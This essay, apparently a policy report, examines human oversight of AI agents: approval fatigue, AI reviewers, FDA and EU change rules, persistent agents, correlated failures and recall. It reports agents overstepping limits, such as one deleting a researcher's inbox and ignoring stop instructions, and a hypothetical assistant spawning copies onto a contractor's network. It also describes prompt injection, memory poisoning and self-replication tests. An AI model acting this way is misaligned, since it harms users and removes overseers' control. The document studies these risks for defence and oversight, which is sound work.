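The half-hour limit applies most directly to people who only watch an agent. Those who approve its actions face a constant stream of requests instead. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is closer to their situation. It found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a clerk who handles agent requests between phone calls. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

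The same review concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which is a problem for a law that relies on people being aware of it. The bias also affects teams, so the two people who confirm a biometric match may add less protection than two independent checks would.

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some preserve officials' discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect of them. People tend to reject good advice from algorithms and accept bad advice, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. The policies may therefore make a flawed system seem safe and shift the blame for its errors to frontline employees. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their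 form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Green's evidence comes from tool-like systems that make one prediction at a time, so these weaknesses existed before agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make these weaknesses worse, because the user has to pursue a goal while supervising the agent, and because long use of AI erodes the skills needed for supervision. They recommend deliberate points of friction, rotating overseers and regular practice. The evidence on lost skills is still early, and some of it comes from tasks such as essay writing.

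### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier account and 97% in its August 2026 figures. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work going, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

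An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also has the same commercial interest here as in its study of agents in use. Still, the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

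People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They saw few prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas a coder faces many prompts, written as commands, that are nearly all harmless.

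The content of the prompt also matters. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of unsafe actions with an ordinary prompt, but only 32.5% when they also saw the exact details of the action, their original instructions and the log. Those decisions took more than twice as long. Better prompts can make approval more effective, but frequent requests then take more of people's time.

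### Alternatives to approving every step

**Approving only consequential actions** is the most common alternative. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and suggests blocking an action by default when no reviewer is available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar approach in OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which asked the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

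Asking a person less often may even be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that a system referring 500 actions a day to a person can do worse than one referring five, because the reviewer tires. This result comes from a model of fatigue rather than a study of people, although the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

However, fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

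**The power to interrupt** lets an agent work while a person watches and steps in when necessary. But the person has to notice the problem in time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping was simple and cheap. A person could take over if the process could safely wait several minutes, but a failure that developed within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By this reasoning, interruption suits an agent that spends an hour editing backed-up files, but not one that sends money instantly.

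The stop control also has to work outside the model. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. Both instructions were text for the model to interpret, whereas a harness can kill the process regardless of what the model outputs.

Agents that stop to ask use little of a person's time, but they ask only when they recognise a problem, and an overseer is needed largely for the problems they miss. A developer can instead make the agent present a plan before it starts. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people do seem to engage with plans, though many of those rejections may have been about preferred approaches rather than danger. A plan also can't cover everything the agent will encounter, yet Mitchell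 and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

AI reviewers check actions faster and more cheaply than any person can. In August 2026, Anthropic made one the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. This reviewer, a separate model, examines riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

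This reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and its performance didn't decline over a session. On a harder test that Anthropic reported earlier in the year, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would block 800 harmless actions an hour in a fleet that takes 200,000. A reviewer from the same developer as the agent may also share some of the agent's blind spots. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

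Referring difficult cases to a person brings back the original problem, which is that people approve actions that overreach. In a third group in Yan's study, an AI reviewer correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Recognising a consequential action

Defenders of agents can reply that step-by-step approval is the wrong standard. Employers don't approve every email a competent employee sends, Article 14 doesn't require approval of every step, and IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. The reviewer numbers and the evidence on fatigue support this reply. But approving only the important actions requires a person or software to identify them in advance.

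It is sometimes easy to tell from an approval request what an action will do, as with deleting a database. In other cases the effect is not clear from the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

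The hardest cases depend on what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use email, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw data that the user prohibited the agent from sending.

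The furniture maker could make a similar mistake. Suppose it requires approval for any payment to an account that isn't on file. If the agent first adds the fraudster's details to the timber supplier's record, the payment no longer needs approval. The update was the consequential action, though it moved no money and anyone could have undone it at the time. A company that knows about this fraud can require approval for changes to bank details, but the deployer of a general-purpose assistant can't anticipate every such combination.

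Software that tracks where data came from can help. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent made from which sources and compares each proposed action with the user's original restrictions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5%. They also tested an approval screen that briefly stated what an action would do, given the agent's earlier steps. People who used it approved 24.2% of unsafe actions, while people who saw the same facts as a log approved 32.5%. Each group had only 20 people, so this difference could be due to chance.

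AI reviewers have a related problem in judging what a user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Recognising a consequential action therefore also depends on knowing what the user wanted, which often only the user can clarify.

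## Agents that keep running and change after approval

Product regulation usually assumes that the product on sale is the same one that was tested. Before selling a product, a manufacturer defines it, states its purpose, and shows that it is safe enough for that purpose. A major change requires a new assessment. This works if the product stays the same between assessments and somebody knows when it changes, but either condition may not hold for an agent.

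### Locked algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this approach to software that diagnoses or treats disease. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result every time for the same input and doesn't change with use. The AI devices the agency had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked.

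Suppose a company sells a locked program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA reviews the evidence before the program goes on sale, and every hospital then runs the version the agency reviewed. The company can still improve the program, but it may have to return to the agency if a change creates a risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance. Retraining the program to find more cancers would probably count. Selling it for definitive diagnosis instead of as an aid to the radiologist would probably count too, because that changes its intended use.

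Under this arrangement, changes to the product are easy to spot because the company has to release a new version. A locked program can still become less accurate when its surroundings change, for example if the hospital buys a different scanner.

An agent built on a frozen language model would usually not meet the FDA's definition of a locked algorithm. Language models generally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. Testing an agent on one invoice therefore only helps estimate how often it will get such invoices right, whereas testing a locked algorithm on one image shows what it will always do with that image.

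### Approving changes in advance

The FDA acknowledged in 2019 that its traditional approach wasn't designed for software that keeps learning. It responded with the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress put them into law.

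According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The mammogram company might plan to retrain its program twice a year on images from new scanners. Its plan would specify the test images, the share of cancers a new version must find, and what happens if that version falls short. The 2024 version of the guidance also covers software that updates itself automatically. The agency therefore doesn't require a person to approve every update, as long as each one follows a procedure the agency has already reviewed.

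This works when the manufacturer can list the changes beforehand and control when they happen. Generative AI, which produces text or other content, makes both harder. The FDA took up the problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can change through their models, prompts, guardrails and ways of retrieving information. The supplier of the underlying model may also update it without any action by the device manufacturer. Depending on the change, the FDA might require anything from a note in the manufacturer's records to prior authorisation.

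Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that current quality rules require manufacturers to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but that a generative device's performance may drift without any single change that would trigger a check.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) supports the idea, arguing that a study before sale tests one version months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, so its clients would benefit from lighter requirements before sale. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

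The trade is most attractive when errors show up quickly and people can correct them. Checking a sample every week may be enough for software that drafts advice for a doctor to read, but it protects patients much less when an agent changes their medication by itself. The FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents, though it asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

### What can change around a fixed model

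The furniture maker's payment agent could start behaving differently in several ways without any change to its model's weights.

| What changes | Who can change it | Possible effect on the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose messages it reads | It notes that a supplier's small overcharges are normal and stops querying them |
| Tools | The company, or whoever runs an outside tool server | It gains the power to edit suppliers' bank details |
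| Instructions | The company, and sometimes individual users | "Pay on time" becomes "never incur a late fee", and it stops holding doubtful invoices |
| Websites and documents | Whoever publishes them | It reads a new account number on a supplier's hacked website |
| Other agents | Their owners | A supplier's billing agent starts marking every invoice as urgent |

An agent may respond differently when a website changes, even though the agent itself has not changed. Whether an earlier assessment still holds depends on whether the tests covered that sort of input. Memory is different because it carries the effect of one input into later tasks.

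A case study in IMDA's framework shows how stored information can cause errors without any attacker. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires using old questionnaires and policy documents. During early development, the agent tended to answer inaccurately when its files included expired versions of a document or old questionnaires based on them. The team fixed this by recording versions and expiry dates and having ordinary software select only the current documents. Cyber Sierra doesn't report how often the errors occurred.

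IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, and possibly a full governance review for model updates. But the change to "never incur a late fee" is only a few words long and could cost the furniture maker far more than a model update would. It would be safer to test how any change affects the agent's actions and set the level of review accordingly.

### When a new tool calls for a new assessment

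The EU AI Act requires an assessment of a high-risk system before sale and another after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use.

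The payment agent isn't high-risk, so a new payment tool wouldn't trigger this rule. A recruitment agent gives a better test. Suppose a company sells one that ranks job applicants for a recruiter, who decides whom to interview, and the company then adds a tool that its original assessment didn't mention:

- **A calendar tool** books interviews with the applicants the recruiter has chosen. This probably isn't a substantial modification, because the agent still ranks applicants for a person and the new task is clerical.
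- **An email tool** lets the agent reject low-ranked applicants by itself. This very likely is one, because the agent now makes decisions that used to be the recruiter's, and the human oversight in the original assessment no longer protects those applicants.
- **A web search tool** lets the agent look up applicants before ranking them. The purpose is the same, but the agent now reads pages that nobody has vetted. They may reveal an applicant's religion or health, or contain text written to manipulate the agent.

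The search tool is the hardest case. It could affect the system's accuracy and security, but the Act doesn't say how large an effect on compliance has to be to count, or how specific a provider's plans must be. A provider that named the search tool in its original assessment and tested it would have a strong case that the change was planned. A statement that the agent "may connect to further tools" can't be enough, since it would exempt almost any change. A list of permitted kinds of tool, with a test for each, falls between these two and would resemble an FDA change control plan.

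The Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. It is unclear whether an agent that only writes notes to itself "continues to learn" in this sense, or whether anybody has modified the system when an outside server adds a tool to the agent's list.

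Nannini and colleagues say that expected adaptation is particularly hard to distinguish from substantial modification in agents. They report that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes while a system runs. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. This is a legal analysis, not a court ruling, and it doesn't rule out compliance by a provider that can trace what changed. They advise starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

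The answer is clearer when the agent's purpose changes. If the furniture maker had its payment agent decide which private customers could buy on credit, it would take on the duties of a provider because the new use is high-risk, even if it had bought the agent from another company.

### Agents that outlast their task

A tool-like system stops when people stop using it. A persistent agent can start work on a schedule or when a message arrives, so it may keep working after everyone has stopped thinking about it.

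Some companies already run persistent agents. IMDA describes a system at Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, in which 26 agents work around the clock, sending morning briefings, archiving company information, and finding and fixing network problems. The company mentions no failures in its account, so readers can't judge from it how risky persistent agents are. Agents can also be useful without being persistent. The Singapore bank OCBC has agents that draft memos on where customers' wealth came from, and they run only when a predefined workflow starts them.

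**Lasting access.** An agent needs credentials, such as a password or digital key, to use other systems, and these may stay valid after the task is done. Permissions can also last longer than the user expects. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, but approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command. IMDA gives an illustrative example, not a reported attack, in which a user approves a command pattern for fetching documentation and a later command that fits the pattern also writes an unexpected file. A lasting permission therefore needs another safeguard, and CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval if it detects the difference.

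**Missing owners.** IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation creates agents faster than it can track them. It recommends giving every agent its own identity and tying it to a department, a human user or a supervising agent. This makes the agent's actions easier to trace, but it also means the agent keeps its access unless somebody remembers to remove it. If the furniture maker's agent used the clerk's login instead, closing the clerk's account when they leave would also cut off the agent. A department is therefore a safer owner than an individual, and naming another agent as the owner only helps if a person is responsible for that agent. IMDA presents sprawl as a risk to plan for, and there is little public evidence on how many ownerless agents exist or how much harm they do.

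**Bad information in memory.** Suppose the payment agent accepts the fraudulent message about the timber supplier's bank account and saves the new account number in its notes with the words "New account confirmed". Next month it would take the number from its notes, so deleting the message wouldn't fix the problem. Restarting the agent wouldn't help either if it reloaded its memory. One successful deception could redirect every later payment meant for that supplier. Security specialists call deliberate attacks of this kind memory poisoning.

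OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running an autonomous assistant through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, combines several of these problems. It launched with limited security controls. In May 2026 IMDA released a case study on using it, based on the experience of Singapore government agencies and of companies including Grab and Microsoft. The concerns it lists include weak access controls, exposure of sensitive data, add-ons from unknown suppliers, and memory poisoning. IMDA advises organisations to give OpenClaw agents their own credentials, log everything they do, and keep them away from financial transactions and employees' main devices.

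The case study shows that OpenClaw's default settings are permissive and that organisations with practical experience consider it hard to deploy safely. It doesn't document any case of a poisoned memory or an abandoned agent causing harm, so it can't show how often either happens. IMDA also advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods, which removes much of the reason for having an always-on assistant.

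### Ordinary software changes too

One might object that none of this is special to agents. ByteDance's recommendation system, Monolith, changes every few minutes, and companies update cloud software all the time without asking a regulator. Long before businesses had AI agents, they had accounts that everyone had forgotten and passwords that never expired.

The objection is largely right about change. Recommender systems can learn from strangers' behaviour without anyone reviewing what they have learned, much as an agent can save a stranger's message to its memory. Ordinary cloud updates are easier to control, because a developer writes them and can usually test them first and reverse them afterwards. But regulators may tolerate constant change in most software only because most of it never needed approval, so their tolerance doesn't show that the change is safe. The FDA does control changes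 to software when a mistake could injure a patient.

Agency matters more once a system has been forgotten. A script that pays every invoice matching a purchase order may keep running for years after its owner leaves, but it will keep applying the same rule. A forgotten payment agent has the same access to the bank, but it also reads incoming mail and decides what to do about it, so an outsider could give it a new task by writing to it. An abandoned recommender can also do harm as it keeps learning, but it can't send money unless someone has connected it to a system that can.

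### Remedies and their limits

Permissions that expire are probably the best protection against forgotten agents, because they work even if nobody remembers the agent. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authority to a fixed time or session. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, does this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. If nobody issues a new credential, the agent can't pay anyone.

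Expiry has drawbacks, though. An agent might lose access while the clerk is on holiday and miss a payment, so the company needs a backup. People could also come to approve frequent renewals automatically, as they do other approvals. An agent with a poisoned memory can still send money to the wrong account while its credential is valid, unless the credential also restricts the recipients. Somebody would also have to decide how often the proposed autonomy certificates need renewing.

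An inventory lists a company's agents, who is responsible for them and what they can access. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system, which can then remove identities the company no longer needs. The inventory will miss an OpenClaw agent that an employee has installed privately and connected through their own login. The inventory is more effective if the company's systems refuse access to unregistered agents, but those systems may not be able to tell an agent using an employee's login from the employee.

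Reassessment works best when the company decides in advance what will trigger it. IMDA suggests triggers such as a model update, a modified tool, a new business context, a drop in performance or a change in the law. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, the team that maintains a report-writing agent watches for model changes instead of leaving this to users. Innolitics has proposed running the same performance test every night to detect changes to a cloud model that the supplier may not announce. For an agent, the test would have to use its current instructions and tools and a copy of its memory, because a copy without that memory could pass while the agent in use was relying on a false note stored there.

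Continuous monitoring can catch problems that no planned trigger covers. IMDA recommends recording each step and setting alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts or too many repeated tool calls. A payment to the fraudster would set off neither alert, because the agent has permission to pay and the transfer looks normal. The company could add an alert for any payment to a new account, but it would have to hold the money until somebody checked. Monitoring after the event helps the company investigate and may prevent the next payment, but it is a poor substitute for limiting actions that can't be undone.

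A company also needs a reliable way to shut an agent down. IMDA advises preparing procedures to take malfunctioning agents offline, with a fallback for the work they were doing, but several commercial products have no documented way to stop an agent mid-task. If the furniture maker ends the agent's process but leaves its schedule in place, the agent may start again the next morning. The company has to remove the schedule, cancel the agent's credentials, stop any other agents it started, and find out which tasks it left half finished. Before restarting the agent, somebody should check its memory or restore a version from before the problem began.

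These steps are manageable for one agent on the company's own computers but much harder if copies are running elsewhere. Recalling a model that other people have already downloaded may be impossible.

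## Copies of the same agent

The furniture maker's payment agent is probably one of many. If the company bought it from a software firm, a thousand other workshops may be running agents with the same model and nearly the same instructions. Any software can be copied, not just agents, but a fault in one copy is often in all of them, and stopping one copy does not stop the rest.

### What a copy contains

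Copying an agent can mean copying its weights, its instructions and surrounding software, or its memory. The agents in the thousand workshops would share the same weights and most of the same instructions, but only the furniture maker's agent would have notes about the furniture maker's timber supplier.

A developer pays to train a model once, and each further instance costs only the computing power it uses. One set of weights on one server can handle many requests at the same time. By contrast, a company that wants a second experienced clerk has to train another person, who will take about as long to learn the job as the first and will make somewhat different mistakes. Some agents can also start their own helpers. Kimi K2.5, for example, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

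### The same average, a different risk

If 1,000 instances of an agent each handle one invoice, and each has a 0.001 chance of paying a fraudster, the expected number of bad payments is one. That number is the same whether the instances fail independently or all together.

The number of failures varies much more when instances fail together than when they fail independently. For *n* independent instances that each fail with probability *p*, the variance, which measures how far the number of failures tends to be from its average, is *np*(1 − *p*). With 1,000 instances and a failure probability of 0.001, that is 0.999. If the instances always fail together, there are either 1,000 failures or none, and the variance is *n*²*p*(1 − *p*), or 999.

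| | Independent failures | Failures all together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | About 1 | About 999 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than five failures | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The agents that fail together look safer most of the time, because 999 rounds in 1,000 pass without a bad payment. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. A bank could easily absorb one bad payment per round, but it might struggle with a thousand on the same afternoon.

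Real copies fall somewhere between failing independently and all failing together. If the failures of any two copies have correlation ρ, the variance in the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). A correlation of only 0.01 raises the variance from about 1 to about 11, so even weak links between failures matter when there are many copies.

The correlation is below 1 because the workshops receive different invoices, their agents have different notes, and the model generates its words partly at random. But METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, so repeated runs of one model share many of their failures. An attacker can also raise the correlation deliberately by finding a message that fools one copy and sending it to every company that uses the agent.

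Tool-like systems share this problem up to a point. A thousand copies of the assistant would make the same mistake in a thousand drafts, but each draft would go to a different clerk. Many clerks would accept the draft, since people often accept a machine's bad advice, but some would call the supplier, and one call might be enough to expose the fraud and warn the others.

### Monoculture before agents

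Researchers first studied shared failure in tool-like systems, mainly those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. They called it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the usual worry as a trade-off, in which a shared algorithm makes better decisions in normal times but much worse ones after an unexpected shock. It also shows that monoculture carries risks even without a shock.

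Copies of the same agent may also give one person the same wrong answer everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service. An applicant whom that service misjudges could lose access to many employers at once. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider this unfair even if the service is accurate overall.

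It isn't obvious how much two agents must share before they fail in the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably produced more uniform outcomes. Results were mixed for systems adapted from one general-purpose model, because the method of adaptation made a large difference. Two agents built on the same model may therefore fail less alike than their common origin suggests, particularly if their deployers have set them up differently.

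### Different models, similar mistakes

The natural remedy is to use different models, but the choice is limited. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to almost 99.9%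 of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

However, models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. An error in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share a mistake when they had all found the right answer, which could explain some of the extra agreement among them.

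Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would have got none. Employers would want some of this agreement, since a person who doesn't fit the job should rank low on every list.

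Newer work asks whether a second model makes a good check on the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) judge the same true and false claims. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is the error that comparing their answers can't reveal. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, that share is:

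*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the agent accepts 10% of false claims and its reviewer accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.5% of false claims. Using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, both would miss 2.9% of false claims if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they came from different families. Both rates are several times 0.5%, and choosing a reviewer from a different family removes only a small part of the difference.

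Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, the different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The researchers conclude that a reviewer's accuracy matters more than its family. They also cite work in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

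This is a reason for the furniture maker to spend less effort on finding a reviewer from another company and more on checks that don't use a language model at all, such as having the bank block payments to accounts not on file.

### Recalling a model

A provider that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers, where its customers' agents send their requests. If the provider replaces the model, adds a filter or switches the model off, the change reaches every dependent agent at once. A government can also cut off access by giving the provider an order. In 2026 the US Commerce Department cited unspecified national security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary from the American think tank CFR. The order would have achieved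 very little if people abroad had already downloaded the weights.

Withdrawing a hosted model is still disruptive, because a thousand workshops would stop paying their suppliers on the same day. It also doesn't fix everything that could be wrong with an agent, because each company keeps its agent's memory, credentials and schedule. If the furniture maker connects its agent to another model, the new model will read the same false note about the timber supplier's bank account.

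Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. It can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or delete the old one, and nobody has a list of everyone who has copied the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, notes that developers can't patch weaknesses in open-weight models. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and switch off any separate monitoring system. A hosted model is in much the same position if somebody steals its weights.

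Withdrawing a dangerous hosted model therefore gives defenders time to repair their systems before an equally capable open-weight model appears, which nobody can withdraw. That time seems to be shrinking. Through most of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed models at cyber tasks. More recently, the AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at these tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

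A developer has more influence before publication. The institute cites early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning a harmful ability without damaging its useful ones. It isn't yet clear how well this works in practice.

A downloaded chatbot is as hard to recall as a downloaded agent, but it does nothing unless someone uses it. An agent with a schedule and a bank login may keep working without a user.

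### Which agent to stop

Stopping an agent that keeps making the same mistake solves the problem only if the fault is confined to that instance. Other copies of the agent may share the fault, whereas a clerk's habit leaves the company when the clerk is dismissed.

| Where the fault lies | Which copies share it | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every agent that uses the model, at any company | A new version, which reaches hosted copies only |
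| Instructions or tools | Every agent with the same set-up | An edit by whoever maintains the set-up |
| Memory | Every instance that reads the same notes | Removing the false note or restoring an older version |
| A chance choice in one run | That run, though others may repeat it | Limits on what any single run can do |

Suppose the agent pays the €4,800 to the fraudster and the bank bars it from making payments. If its weights made it easy to fool, the agent at the workshop next door has the same weakness and is still paying invoices. If the cause was a false note in one company's files, barring all thousand copies would punish the other 999 companies for it. The furniture maker could also start a fresh instance under a new account, and it would be the same agent in every way that matters to the bank. A ban has to apply to something that lasts longer than an instance, such as the company,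 the account or the model version. Agent identifiers can help enforce the ban only if they show which of these an agent shares with others.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. Thin identity, as they call it, connects each action to the person or company behind it. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. They illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case set in 2030, in which a user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies. Three months later the FBI reports that the user's home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the copy that approved the connection.

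They argue that thin identity isn't enough, because people can't fully control agents that make countless decisions without review. A capable agent would avoid harmful acts if a penalty got in the way of its goals, but penalizing the wrong agent won't deter anyone. They propose a company that people own and AI agents run, with a digital certificate on each of its official actions. Agents would have a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals, since the company would lose its money and computing power if they chose badly. Over time, the company would become a stable entity that the law could hold responsible.

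Penalties can deter an agent only if it has lasting goals that it protects. An instance that pays one invoice and then ends has nothing to lose, and its successor won't know about the penalty unless someone writes it into the instructions or trains the model on it. For such short-lived agents, thin identity is mostly enough, because the deployer can lose money and the developer can change the weights. The case for thick identity is stronger for agents that run for months with their own budgets.

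### Agents that copy themselves

So far, people have decided how many copies of an agent to run. If an agent could install itself on other computers without help, people would no longer control the number of copies and might not know where the copies were.

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing a working copy and keeping access to the computer it ran on. An agent would need to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute had seen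 no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being prompted.

In May 2026 Palisade Research published a test of whether AI models could hack into other computers and copy themselves onto them. Palisade told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately vulnerable computers as targets. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Outside experts said the weights, about 119 gigabytes in one case, would be hard to move through a monitored network unnoticed. They worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own.

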